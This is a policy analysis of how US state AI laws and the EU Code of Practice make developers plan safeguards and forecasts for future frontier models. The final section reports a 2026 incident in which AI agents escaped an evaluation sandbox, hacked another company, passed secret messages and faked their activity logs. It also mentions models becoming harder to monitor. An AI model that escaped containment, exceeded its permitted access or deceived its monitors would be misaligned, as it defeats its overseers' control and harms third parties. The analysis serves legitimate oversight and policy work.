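Legislators in both states considered provisions that came closer to requiring planning, but removed or abandoned most of them. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, went furthest. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a text that would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to implement a written safety protocol, secure the model against theft, and be able to shut everything down promptly, including the training run. The protocol would have had to describe the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown.

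The protocol would also have had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that a model could "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm. This is close to recursive self-improvement, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. Once a year, a senior executive would have signed a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

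SB 1047 would have done fairly well on the planning test. It named a relevant capability, used the start of training as a trigger, required some safeguards to be working by then, and made the developer designate senior staff to ensure compliance. But it required planning only for the next model. A developer could have met every requirement and still waited until it was ready to train a model that might be superintelligent before saying what it would do about superintelligence.

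The draft of SB 53 that an Assembly committee considered on 16 July 2025 was already much lighter than SB 1047, and lawmakers later cut it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes that draft, which required developers to explain their methods "in specific detail". If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for going ahead. Developers also had to publish their risk assessments of internal use, which the enacted law keeps confidential. The committee's amendments added audits starting in 2030 and required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model. The final act includes neither requirement, but it keeps the committee's amendment on capability thresholds.

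The July draft of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk to cover harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted version keeps only "a single incident". The longer phrase would have covered more of the slow scenarios that SB 53 now misses, because a gradual loss of control could qualify as a course of conduct if it eventually killed enough people. A court that compared the two versions would have another reason to read the enacted one narrowly.

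The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the version that takes effect in January 2027. The passed text, as recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to test whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also required appropriate safeguards and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The 2026 amendments replaced all these requirements with California's approach.

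| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Final SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety document due before a set stage** | Yes, training | No | Yes, deployment | No, a standing duty |
| **Tests for use in creating further models** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No rule | No rule |
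| **Ban on release at unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Independent audits** | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | No | No |

An earlier print of New York's bill from the State Senate required audits, but the text that the legislature passed did not. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), however, reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement and then removed it. The earlier print also required a company to write a protocol before training its first qualifying model.

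### Why California chose transparency

Newsom objected to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate, not to how far ahead it looked. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and called for "proactive guardrails". He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any solution to draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

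Newsom's expert group set out the recommendations behind SB 53 in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains the bill's focus on transparency as a response to a dilemma described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary safeguards, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared. Transparency offers a middle course, in which companies publish what they know and lawmakers can act later on better information, without the state having to choose safeguards now that may be wrong. In its findings, the legislature accordingly refers to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment".

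This is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards in 2025. It is consistent with the view that nobody can specify protections for a system nobody has examined, and with the fact that developers know more about their models than legislators do.

But the argument does not justify limiting the disclosures to current practice. Evidence about today's models helps officials avoid regulating too early; to avoid acting too late, they also need to know what the companies expect to build and how long the safeguards would take. A developer's internal forecast is evidence of that kind, and publishing it would not commit the state to any safeguard. A trajectory analysis also needs such information, yet SB 53 does not require developers to supply it.

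Compulsory forecasts might be poor evidence. A company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation. Because the law penalises misleading statements, its lawyers might also insist on forecast ranges too wide to be useful. These problems also affect risk assessments, which the legislature still decided were worth having.

### Illinois and independent audits

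Illinois requires the audits that California dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten subjects and its phrase "describes how". Developers must publish a framework from 1 January 2028, when yearly audits also begin for companies that already qualify. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

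The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Akerman, a law firm, compares this to securities law, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge it. If a framework contained a dated plan, the auditor could check each year whether the work was on schedule. An auditor of the ten-sentence framework could sign the report after confirming that the committee had met and the company had kept its records.

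## What the EU Code requires developers to say about future models

The ten-sentence framework would not satisfy the EU Code, which requires developers that sign it to write about models they do not have yet. A developer's framework must define a level of danger beyond the one its model has reached, outline the safeguards for that level, and estimate when the company will have a model that reaches it. None of the American state laws requires that estimate. But the Code requires developers to plan only one level ahead, and a company can comply without saying who is building the safeguards or when they will be ready.

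Signatories make these promises in two documents. The framework covers the company's whole approach to severe risk, while a Model Report covers a particular model. The company gives the Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, around the time it puts the model on the market. The company must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before that release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

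### Tiers, safeguards and dates

Samwald and colleagues led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments divided into numbered measures. Measure 4.1 requires a company to define tiers for each risk it identifies, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. A company may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the Code names, which include loss of control. Every signatory must therefore describe a measurable ability that bears on loss of control and that its model does not yet have, which SB 53 does not require.

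The idea came from the companies. In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to define a second set of thresholds by the time one of its models crossed the first. The Code makes this practice a commitment for every signatory.

The company largely decides how far ahead to set the next tier. If it sets the tier just above its current model, the forecast will be easy to make and of little use. If it sets the tier very high, one step may cover everything from a good research assistant to superintelligence, with no new safeguards along the way. The tiers must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could use that requirement to object to either extreme, but the Code has no rule for the distance between tiers.

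Under Measure 1.1, the framework must also contain a "high-level description" of the safeguards the company would need once it reaches each tier, including those it has not yet reached. This partly answers the argument that nobody can specify protections for a system nobody has examined. A company can write in general terms that a model able to do the company's research unsupervised would need a second model to watch it, and work out the engineering later. But "enhanced monitoring and security" is also a high-level description, and a company could write that without having given the matter any thought.

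The same measure requires each signatory to estimate, for every risk that has tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories must also use their "best efforts" to collect relevant evidence while they monitor models already on the market. For instance, a company might track how long its customers leave a model to work alone.

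The company estimates when it will have the model, which may be long before it sells it. A company that planned to use a powerful model only for its own research would still have to include it in the forecast, if the Code already bound the company because of another model on the market.

### An invented company with three tiers

Suppose that a signatory writes its framework in January 2027. It judges the risk of losing control partly by how much AI research a model can do without help, since the Code lists that ability as a source of risk. A real company would also measure how well the model evades monitoring, but research ability is enough to show how the Code works. The company defines three tiers:

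- **Tier 1:** the model completes half of a set of research tasks that each take an expert a week.
- **Tier 2:** the model completes half of a set of research tasks that each take an expert three months.
- **Tier 3:** the model runs the company's entire research programme for a month, without human help, faster than the staff could.

The company's best model has just reached tier 1. The company puts the chance of reaching tier 2 at 20% by the end of June 2027, 35% in the second half of 2027, 30% in 2028, and 15% later or never.

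To justify these numbers, the company writes that the length of task its models can complete has been doubling every three months. Going from week-long tasks to three-month tasks, which are about 13 times as long, takes about 3.7 doublings. At the present pace that would take about 11 months, until early December 2027, the date by which the forecast gives an even chance. The company states its main assumption, that its supply of computing power will keep growing, and its main uncertainty, whether long projects require some skill that short tasks do not test.

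The Code would then require the following entries in the framework:

| Entry | Tier 1 (reached) | Tier 2 (next) | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable definition** | Required | Required | Optional |
| **Outline of the safeguards needed** | Required | Required | Required only if the company defines the tier |
| **Estimated date, with reasons** | Not needed | Required | Not required |
| **Completion date for the safeguards** | Not needed, because they should already work | Not required | Not required |

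Tier 3 is the closest of the three to superintelligence, but the company did not have to include it, because tier 2 already meets the requirement for a tier beyond its current model. Once the company defines tier 3, it must outline safeguards for it. It does not have to give a date for tier 3, because the forecast only has to cover the step beyond tier 1. The Code thus gives a company a small reason to define fewer tiers, since it has to write and defend more for each one it adds.

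Once the company wants to release a model that has reached tier 2, its framework must define a tier 3. Suppose a model reaches tier 2 in December 2027 and the company plans to release it in February 2028. The company could wait until January to define tier 3 and the safeguards it would need. By then it would have a model that can do three months of expert research unaided, which might help it reach tier 3 by the summer. The company would have met its commitments on tiers and still have only a few months to design, build and test its most important safeguards.

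Even for tier 2, the framework would leave out how long the new monitoring system takes to build and test. If that takes nine months and work begins on 1 January 2027, the system will be ready at the end of September. If the forecast's probabilities are spread evenly within each period, the chance that tier 2 arrives before then is 20% plus half of 35%, or about 38%. A board that saw this figure would probably want to start sooner, hire more people or slow the research down. But the AI Office could not calculate it from the framework alone, because the Code requires the forecast but not the time needed to build and test the system.

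### The 12-month assessment

A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months after it places a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is or will become inadequate. Examples of such grounds in Measure 1.3 include an upcoming change in how the signatory develops its models, if the change could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable, and a model that is likely to develop materially different capabilities. A decision to let models run most of the research would clearly qualify, so the signatory should reassess its framework before making that change.

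The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop, sell and use its models over the next 12 months. California's yearly review has no such requirement. If the invented company found in June 2027 that task lengths were doubling every two months, it would have good reason to do the assessment early and revise its forecast. It would also have to record the update and the reason for it in a changelog.

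The company must also check whether it has followed its own framework. If it finds a risk that it will not follow the framework in future, it must make a "remediation plan". This is one of the few places where the Code uses the word "plan" for something a company must produce, and the plan concerns the existing framework. If that framework sets no dates for safeguards, a delay in introducing them would be unlikely to count as a failure to follow it.

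Twelve months is a long horizon for AI product development, but it may be short for safeguards that require new research or new buildings. The assessment also covers whether the company's "processes and measures" are appropriate for the risks. A company might conclude that its process for choosing safeguards is sound without having chosen any for the models it expects in November.

### What the Model Report adds

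Under Measure 7.2, the company must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The explanation must include a safety margin that accounts for the model improving after testing, tests underestimating it, and people or the model itself getting around safeguards. The company must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its argument would fail.

The invented company might write that its argument holds only while the model cannot finish research tasks longer than a month, does not recognise the company's tests, and shows in its written reasoning how it reaches its answers. A regulator can treat the failure of any of these conditions as a warning sign, and the company must then update the report within a reasonable time. Some of the conditions are already relevant to current models. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission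 has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These conditions show when the current model's safeguards are no longer enough, but they do not have to warn of the next tier in advance. A company could list conditions that are met only on the day the model becomes dangerous. That list would be accurate but leave no time to prepare.

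Measure 7.3 requires the company to outline the methods and resources it plans to use to improve the model over the next six months, including the role of other AI models in that work. The company must also describe how the abilities and tendencies of future versions and more advanced models may differ from those of its current models, and which new safeguards it plans to add for them. Another measure requires it to explain how it expects to use the model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. Together, these disclosures should show the AI Office how far a company has gone towards letting its models build their successors.

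In a report filed in March 2027, the invented company might write:

> Until September we will train the model further on research tasks that an older model writes and grades. We expect the next version to complete tasks that take an expert a month. Before we use it in our own research, we intend to restrict its access to our training code and add a second monitoring model.

This counts as a plan because it names an ability the company's models lack, gives a period, and states which safeguards should be working before a particular use begins. The Code does not require all of this. The entry must include "any" new safeguards the company intends to add, so a company that intends none can leave it almost empty. It is also unclear whether the six-month limit applies only to the development methods or to the whole entry. If it applies only to the methods, a company should describe advanced models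 it is planning for 2028 and the protections it has in mind for them.

A signatory must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market, so each report gives the AI Office a new view of the next half-year. But the Code makes an exception when the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report. A company could rely on this exception if it left its public model unchanged for a year and put all its effort into a far stronger one in-house. The regular updates would then stop during the most important work. The company would still have to keep its framework's forecast current, so the AI Office should learn that a date had moved, though not necessarily how the company was developing the new model.

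### The duty not to proceed

Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to setting a deadline. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and it may have to withhold or withdraw the model. The enacted California and New York laws contain no such rule.

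The invented company must therefore have its tier 2 safeguards ready when its model reaches tier 2, whether or not its framework gives a date. If the model reaches tier 2 in November 2027 and the monitoring system is unfinished, the company should stop developing or using the model until it can show that the risk is acceptable. It would lose months of work, so a company that takes this requirement seriously has a strong commercial reason to start early and wouldn't need a staffing clause to persuade it.

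The rule is only as strict as the company's own standard of acceptable risk. The company must justify that standard, but it could decide that an unfinished monitoring system and some extra human checks are good enough. "Soon" is also undefined, so a company that expects trouble in ten months could argue for waiting, although one that expects it in three weeks must clearly act now.

Competition may weaken the rule further. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which deal with what a company may do when a rival deploys a capable but possibly unsafe model. They rest on the reasoning that one more such model adds little to a danger that already exists. The signatories' taskforce, in which companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office, discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. CADE published two summaries of the discussion. *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright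 transparency* says the clauses cover a provider that considers changing its safety approach in response to competitors. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says they cover a provider that considers advancing its models' capabilities. Both report that the AI Office insisted that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

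That position leaves the exception open. If a rival released a tier 2 model in October 2027, the invented company could argue that the circumstances were exceptional and go ahead with its monitoring system half built. In a close race between several companies, a rival's release is ordinary, and the clause would apply just when the safeguards mattered most. The reasoning behind the clauses also suits some risks better than others. A second model that helps people write malicious code may add little to the danger from the first, but a second model that its developer cannot control adds a new danger.

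### Pooled forecasts

The Code lets companies use surveys and forecasts that they produce together. The taskforce discussed a proposal for pooled industry forecasts on 27 March 2026. The discussion involved the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are. It left questions open about how the arrangement would work.

A company that forecasts alone may distort its answer, because an early date invites scrutiny and a late one may worry investors. If companies pooled their forecasts, an outside institute could collect each estimate in confidence and pass on only the combined result. If every company answered the same question, the AI Office could also compare results from year to year and check the industry's accuracy once the forecast dates had passed.

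The companies would first have to agree on what event to forecast, such as the arrival of a model that can do three months of research unaided, and on a test for it. Each signatory defines its own tiers, so one company's tier 2 may be another's tier 3, and an average of their dates would mean very little. The companies might also need advice on competition law, since rivals who exchange forecasts of their future products can draw scrutiny from the EU's competition authorities.

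A harder problem is that the average may hide the one forecast that matters. If five companies gave June 2027, December 2028, March 2029, June 2029 and December 2029 as their best guesses for when the same ability will arrive, the median would be March 2029. The leading company, which expects June 2027, may know something the others do not, such as the results of an unpublished training method. If it is right, officials who prepared for the median would be 21 months late.

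The Code's wording offers some protection against this. A company's estimate "may take into account" pooled forecasts, but the company must still state when it foresees having such a model itself. The leading company could not submit only the median and withhold its own expectation. It would make sense for the AI Office to ask for both figures, and for an explanation whenever they are far apart.

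The AI Office's publicly reported later work has dealt with other parts of the Code. CADE's summaries of the July meeting mention no forecasts, although the taskforce did discuss how companies can learn from the way people use their models, which is one source of evidence for timelines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. In the autumn the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), it asked how often models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. These questions are about the past, but the answers could expose a poor forecast if the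 models did things their developers had not expected until later.

The AI Office has also shown some interest in future developments. Uuk writes that in November 2026 it presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to an advisory body under the AI Act. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting warned in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier AI and working out what it meant for the office. They called for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record. Without such people, the office would have trouble recognizing when a forecast was convenient rather than careful.

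### The Code on the planning test

The Code does better than the state laws on the first four questions of the planning test. A signatory has to name a capability its models have not reached, because it must define a measurable tier above them. For loss of control, that capability will often concern research or evading oversight, though the company may choose a modest one. The company also has to estimate when its models will reach that tier, as a range or a set of probabilities, but both the capability and the estimate cover only one tier.

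The Code only partly requires companies to plan safeguards for future models. A company must outline the safeguards each risk tier would need, and under Measure 4.2 it may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. It does not have to commit to having a specific safeguard working by a given date, or say how long the work will take.

The Code's eighth commitment also requires a company to make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its handling of systemic risk, and to describe this division of responsibility in its framework. Its management must see that these people have appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these duties and offers companies a checklist for assigning responsibilities. But the framework doesn't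 have to describe the budget, and the resources are for managing risk in general. The invented company could name a head of risk with a staff of 60 without assigning any of them to the tier 2 monitoring system.

### Short-range planning or general description

These provisions can be read as requiring developers to do real planning, though only for the near future. The signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, to assess and reduce systemic risk, and to keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art". An estimate without proper reasons would fall short of that standard. A written forecast can also be checked against what happens later. If the invented company gives itself a 20% chance of reaching tier 2 by June 2027 and reaches it in February, it may just have been unlucky. But if its models reach tiers earlier than forecast three times in a row, the AI Office will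 have good grounds to demand a better method and a wider safety margin.

A sceptic would answer that the requirements are too general to bind anyone. The recitals describe information about future developments as "subject to change", so a company can abandon a planned safeguard and say it never promised to keep it. Martino Lena's Tech Policy Press article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) argues that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance. Lena points out that companies decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem for biological risk, where companies have so much discretion over methods and reporting formats that their evaluations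 are hard to compare. Forecasts would be even harder to compare because the tiers differ as well as the methods. An open letter summarised by Uuk, whose supporters include Stuart Russell, objects that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims.

A company could write a minimal entry: "We expect to exceed tier 1 between 2027 and 2032. At tier 2 we would strengthen our monitoring and security. The main uncertainty is the pace of research." The AI Office could reject this because it gives no reasons for the dates and states no assumptions. If the company added a page on past trends in computing power, the entry would be much harder to reject, even though the company would still have decided nothing about what to build.

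The sceptic is therefore mostly right about safeguards, since a vague promise can never turn out to be false. The case that the Code imposes a real duty is stronger for the dates, because a forecast can prove wrong and outsiders can compare it with the company's public statements. If OpenAI, which has signed the Code, gave the AI Office a range that ran to 2032 for a true automated AI researcher, it would have to explain why it doubted its public goal of March 2028.

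## Who reads the frameworks, and what the penalties attach to

A forecast or promise in a framework has little effect unless somebody reads it and can act when the company falls short. California and New York rely mainly on the public to read frameworks. They can fine a developer that publishes nothing or breaks its own promises, but they cannot directly fine one whose framework is merely weak. The European Commission can fine a developer for inadequate safeguards, and its AI Office sees the full framework, though the public may see very little of it.

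### Where the documents go

In California, a large frontier developer publishes its framework on its own website. No agency has to approve it or receive a copy. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It has to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years.

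A company could legitimately black out much of a serious plan for superintelligence, including its training methods, the dates it expects for future models and the weak points in its security. Readers might learn that the framework has a section on future models but not what it says. The attorney general could presumably demand the full version during an investigation, but the act gives no agency routine access to it.

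Developers report risks from in-house use separately and confidentially. Every three months, a developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, though it can set another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The act lets the office forward reports of incidents and reports from whistleblowers to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention forwarding these summaries. If a company wrote in March that its models would be running most of its research by the summer, the office might be unsure whether it could tell the legislature.

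The office also cannot punish developers, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have put the attorney general in charge of incident reports as well.

New York has the same rules on publication and redaction but gives its regulator a little more control. Developers send their quarterly summaries to the new office in the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to use a different schedule. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, the only official who can sue. Developers do not have to file the framework itself, although the office could require that through rulemaking.

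In the EU, the AI Office receives frameworks and Model Reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows a company to deliver its Model Report up to 15 working days late only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company first sends an interim report on why the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can also ask for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards, and for evidence of the company's key decisions about risk.

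The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 commits a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could decide that nobody outside the AI Office needs its estimate of when its next tier of model will arrive. Outside researchers would then have no forecast to compare with events, and the AI Office alone would be responsible for noticing a bad one.

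### Who checks that the text is true

Readers of a published framework can see what a company promises but usually can't tell whether it keeps the promise. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

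*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check it. But it also says that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and respond to the new problems that recursive self-improvement would bring.

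Whistleblowers may be the best check on a developer's plan. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and, in most cases, share those reports with their directors every quarter.

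Suppose a framework promises that a team of forty will build a monitoring system, and an employee knows the team has only two people. The employee can report a broken promise. If the framework had never mentioned a team, the employee would have to show that the shortage of staff was itself a substantial danger, which is much harder. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

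### What each law can punish

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its framework. New York penalizes the same conduct by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the 2026 amendments, according to Morrison Foerster.

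A $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold, and about 26 minutes for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company released five models without a safeguard it had promised, a court might count five violations, but even $5 million could be far less than the cost of delaying one important release.

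Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they are not subject to these penalties because the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large frontier developers.

European fines can be much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

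The size of a fine matters less for planning than which kind of failure leads to one. The table compares a company that publishes nothing, one that breaks a promise, and one that faithfully follows a poor framework.

| What the company does | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes no framework | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No fine for this alone, but a signatory without a framework would struggle to show that it meets the AI Act |
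| Promises not to use a model until a monitoring system works, then uses it anyway | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | A fine only if its handling of the risk also breaches the AI Act |
| Follows a framework that covers every required subject but has weak safeguards | No penalty | No penalty, if the description is detailed enough | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if the Commission shows that the company failed to mitigate systemic risk |

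If a California framework left out one of the ten required subjects, it would not be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could seek a penalty. A framework that covered all ten but clearly described poor safeguards would still meet that requirement. The ban on misleading statements applies only if the company misrepresents its safeguards, for instance by claiming that a monitoring system catches nearly all attempts to evade it when the company's own tests show that it misses half.

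CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the duty to reduce risk comes from the EU's AI Act itself. A company with a weak framework therefore could not defend itself by proving that it had followed that framework. The European Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

Even in the EU, the Commission would find it difficult to fine a developer for failing to plan for superintelligence. It would have to show that having no safeguards for a model expected in 2028 is a failure to manage risk now. The Code would help its case, because a signatory that had not outlined safeguards for its next tier would have departed from an agreed way of complying with the Act. But the Code is voluntary, so the departure would only be evidence of a breach. A company that had written an outline for one tier ahead, even with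 little detail, would be harder still to fine.

### Whether binding promises make companies promise less

The state penalties give companies a reason to promise less. A company that promised a working monitoring system by June 2028 and finished it in September could owe a million dollars, while a competitor that neither promised nor built one would owe nothing.

The fine is probably too small to make a large developer leave dates out. A lawsuit could still hurt the company in other ways, because the attorney general might obtain internal documents and the company would have to explain itself in public. Developers also have less reason to leave dates out because they can change their frameworks. A company that saw in April 2028 that it would miss its June date could move the date to September, so long as it published its reasons. This makes an ambitious promise less risky for the company,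 but also less useful to the public, because the company can withdraw it shortly before it falls due.

Defenders of transparency would reply that published promises attract scrutiny, and that a company with an empty framework looks worse than its rivals. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public allegation under SB 53, which gives some support to both sides. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework.

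The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

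Within about a week, the Midas Project, a small group with no legal powers, had compared a release with a published promise, and OpenAI, one of the world's largest AI companies, had to respond. Supporters of the law hoped for this kind of scrutiny. But it was possible only because OpenAI had tied a particular safeguard to a particular level of risk. A promise of "appropriate safeguards for high-risk models" would have given the group almost nothing to point to. OpenAI also relied on a reading of unclear wording to defend itself, so other companies may conclude that unclear wording is useful.

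The dispute also showed that a developer keeps most of the discretion for itself when a safeguard is triggered by a capability it cannot measure well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work alone for long periods, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since companies choose their own plan and may change it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

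It is harder to tell why four large developers have weakened their pledges to pause. The law may have made promises riskier, or competition may have made pausing riskier. The law seems to create a real but modest incentive to promise less, and this incentive is probably strongest for the promises that a plan needs, which include a date and a named safeguard. The Code reduces the problem by requiring signatories to write a forecast.

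### Whether the July 2026 break-in was a critical safety incident

A law that made companies plan would also need to tell the state when the plans were failing. SB 53's main mechanism for this is the duty to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours and uses the same definition, which has four parts:

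- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

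The break-in of July 2026 tested this definition. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability when hundreds of its agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was right about the first three parts of the definition. Nobody died or suffered a physical injury, and the damage was apparently far less than a billion dollars. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the act counts loss of control only if it hurts someone.

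The part about deception is harder to decide. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that investigated the attack, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring.

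The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to their test, did limited damage and were never close to causing a disaster. The attorney general could answer that hundreds of agents worked together, without human direction, to break into another company and hid part of what they did. The attorney general could add that agents that can do this and disregard their limits are much more likely to cause a billion-dollar cyberattack than agents that stay within them. The second argument seems stronger, though the wording allows either.

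Snow also testified before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. After the findings came out, the Office of Emergency Services still told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not settle whether the act covers this incident.

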